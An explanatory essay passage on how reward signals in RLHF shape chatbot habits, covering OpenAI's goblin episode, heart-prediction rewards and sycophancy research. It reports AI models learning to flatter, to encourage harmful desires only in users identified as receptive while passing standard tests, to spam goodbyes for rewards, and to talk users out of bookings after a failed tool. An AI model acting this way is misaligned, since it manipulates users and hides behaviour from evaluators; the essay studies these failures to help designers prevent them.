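Months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) described training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told the model about a harmful desire, such as taking drugs. When every user rewarded encouragement, the model learned to give it. When only 2% did, it learned to recognise those users from hints about their character and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the trained model and the original.

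The remedies they tried had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when it made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests. They also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In a task where a booking tool had failed, this stopped the model from falsely telling users that the booking had gone through, but the model learned to talk them out of making the booking instead.

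Because a language model played the users, these results show what a model can learn from such ratings, but not how often real people would give them. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used real reactions from users of Meta's chatbot and, unlike OpenAI, published their reward weights. They trained a reward model to predict whether a user would react to a reply with a heart. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 throughout. Each of the three rewards applied to its own set of prompts, so the weights set the balance between three kinds of training rather than combining three scores for the same reply.

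| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get one. At the highest weight, the model sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. Only about one reply in 1,000 initially received a heart, so the highest weight led to about 280 more hearts and nearly 21,000 more replies containing "bye" per million replies.

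Han and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a remedy called gating, in which a reply receives the heart reward only if it also scores well for helpfulness.

In *CharacterFlywheel*, a later Meta team (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) built AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, but decided against using such predictions as a direct reward. They found that users often skip the thumbs-up on a clarifying question and save it for the final answer, so a model that predicts their ratings scores long answers above clarifying questions. Users also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The team therefore used the predictions only to help choose which replies the chat model should imitate.

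### More goblins with each release

The thumbs signal rewarded users' approval, which OpenAI wanted, but the problem was how much weight it had relative to other aims. The goblins came from a feature that nobody had meant to reward.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company found the cause. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking the model's verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed it mentioning creatures a few times asked OpenAI to include "goblin" and "gremlin" in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time.

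Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, especially in responses to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. Its system prompt instructed the model to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

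### Auditing one reward at a time

OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to help compare responses produced during reinforcement learning. For each task, OpenAI compared how the reward signals scored responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with how they scored responses that did not. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to responses with these words in 76.2% of the audited datasets. OpenAI does not report how many datasets there were or how large the differences were.

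Comparing responses to the same task avoids mistaking a difference between tasks for an effect of mentioning goblins. For example, a reward unaffected by goblins might give 0.8 to every reply about fantasy games and 0.4 to every reply about tax. If five of ten fantasy replies and none of ten tax replies mention goblins, the goblin replies average 0.8 and the other fifteen average 0.53, even though fantasy replies score the same with or without goblins.

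Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove when a reward makes a trait more common. Under the KL formula, the share of responses with the trait rises exactly when

average of exp(R/β) with the trait > average of exp(R/β) without it

where both averages cover the reference model's responses to the same prompt. If the KL penalty is strong, so that β is large, this is nearly the same as comparing average rewards.

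They tested this comparison on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For 30–40% of the prompts, public reward models scored responses that agreed with the user higher on average than responses that corrected the mistake. They then sampled several new responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As they drew more samples, sycophancy became more common on the prompts where agreement had the higher average score and less common on the others.

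Average scores can still be misleading when β is small. For example, if every reply without a goblin scores 0.5, while 90% of goblin replies score 0 and 10% score 1, the goblin replies have the lower average, 0.1. But at β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a goblin by about 15, because it strongly favours the few replies that score 1. An audit should therefore check the highest-scoring responses as well as the averages.

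The comparison also cannot show that the word itself raised the score, because a reply with a goblin may be more playful in other ways. Designers could replace the goblin with a plainer image and score the reply again, though OpenAI does not report such a test. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more direct experiment, in which researchers scored every response with two judges that differed in a hidden preference, then split the reward into the judges' average and the difference between them. The difference accounted for only a few per cent of the reward's variation, but when the researchers trained on the average alone, the preference no longer passed to the model.

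Sometimes designers can find an unwanted feature by reading the grading instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values they thought likely to encourage agreement and had Claude Opus write instructions for grading them. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded responses that "validate [the user's] views". A small Llama model trained with GRPO on such instructions agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite values. For supportiveness, the difference was 6.0 percentage points. But the published part of the Nerdy prompt does not mention creatures, so reading it would not have revealed the problem.

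Some habits can also grow without a direct reward. Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from responses before their reward model scored them, but the average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They concluded that the language model was copying and amplifying the style of earlier turns in the conversation.

### How the habit spread

The Nerdy reward applied only to responses written under the Nerdy prompt. The KL formula gives each prompt its own set of probabilities, so this reward would leave the ideal responses to all other prompts unchanged. But when OpenAI tracked the words during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt.

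The formula does not describe this well because a real model uses the same parameters for every prompt. If training raises the model's internal score for "goblin" by the same amount everywhere, the word's probability rises by about the same factor wherever the word is rare. A fivefold increase might take the word from 1% to 5% of Nerdy responses and from 0.02% to 0.1% of others. This would fit OpenAI's finding, although the company does not say how the change happened inside the model.

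Training can confine a habit to some contexts if the reward discourages it in others. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, the model gave harmful advice to only 2% of users because the other users did not reward it. OpenAI does not mention any signal that discouraged references to goblins outside the Nerdy personality.

The habit could also spread through later training data. OpenAI uses some of a model's own responses for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy examples. If the Nerdy reward makes mentions of creatures more common, more of these examples contain them, and a model trained on the examples mentions creatures even more often. This training reinforces the habit even after the original reward is removed.

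OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and unusually many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were justified. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. GPT-5.5's training had begun before OpenAI found the cause.

The spread of a rewarded behaviour can also be useful. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) rewarded an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, for traits such as truthfulness. These traits also improved in areas the training had not covered, as OpenAI had found in earlier work with its own models. The effect was much weaker in the other models Samyani and Jozdien tried.

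### Different remedies for the two rewards

In the flattery example, lowering the weight on the user signal from 0.8 to 0.5 is enough to give the frank reply the higher score again. Lowering the weight on the Nerdy reward would reduce the incentives to mention goblins and to be playful by the same proportion. To keep the playfulness without the goblins, designers have to change what the reward measures or add a penalty for mentioning goblins.

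OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, which caused mentions of goblins to drop in GPT-5.4. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins, and it filtered creature words out of its training data. For GPT-5.5, it added an instruction to Codex that bans mentioning creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request, as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The instruction suppresses the habit in Codex but leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

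Auditing each reward signal separately would have been less conclusive for the GPT-4o update. It might have shown that the thumbs signal raised the reward for flattery and the primary signal lowered it, but not which effect would be larger. To find that out, OpenAI would have had to compare the weighted total rewards for flattering and frank replies, with all the update's changes in place.
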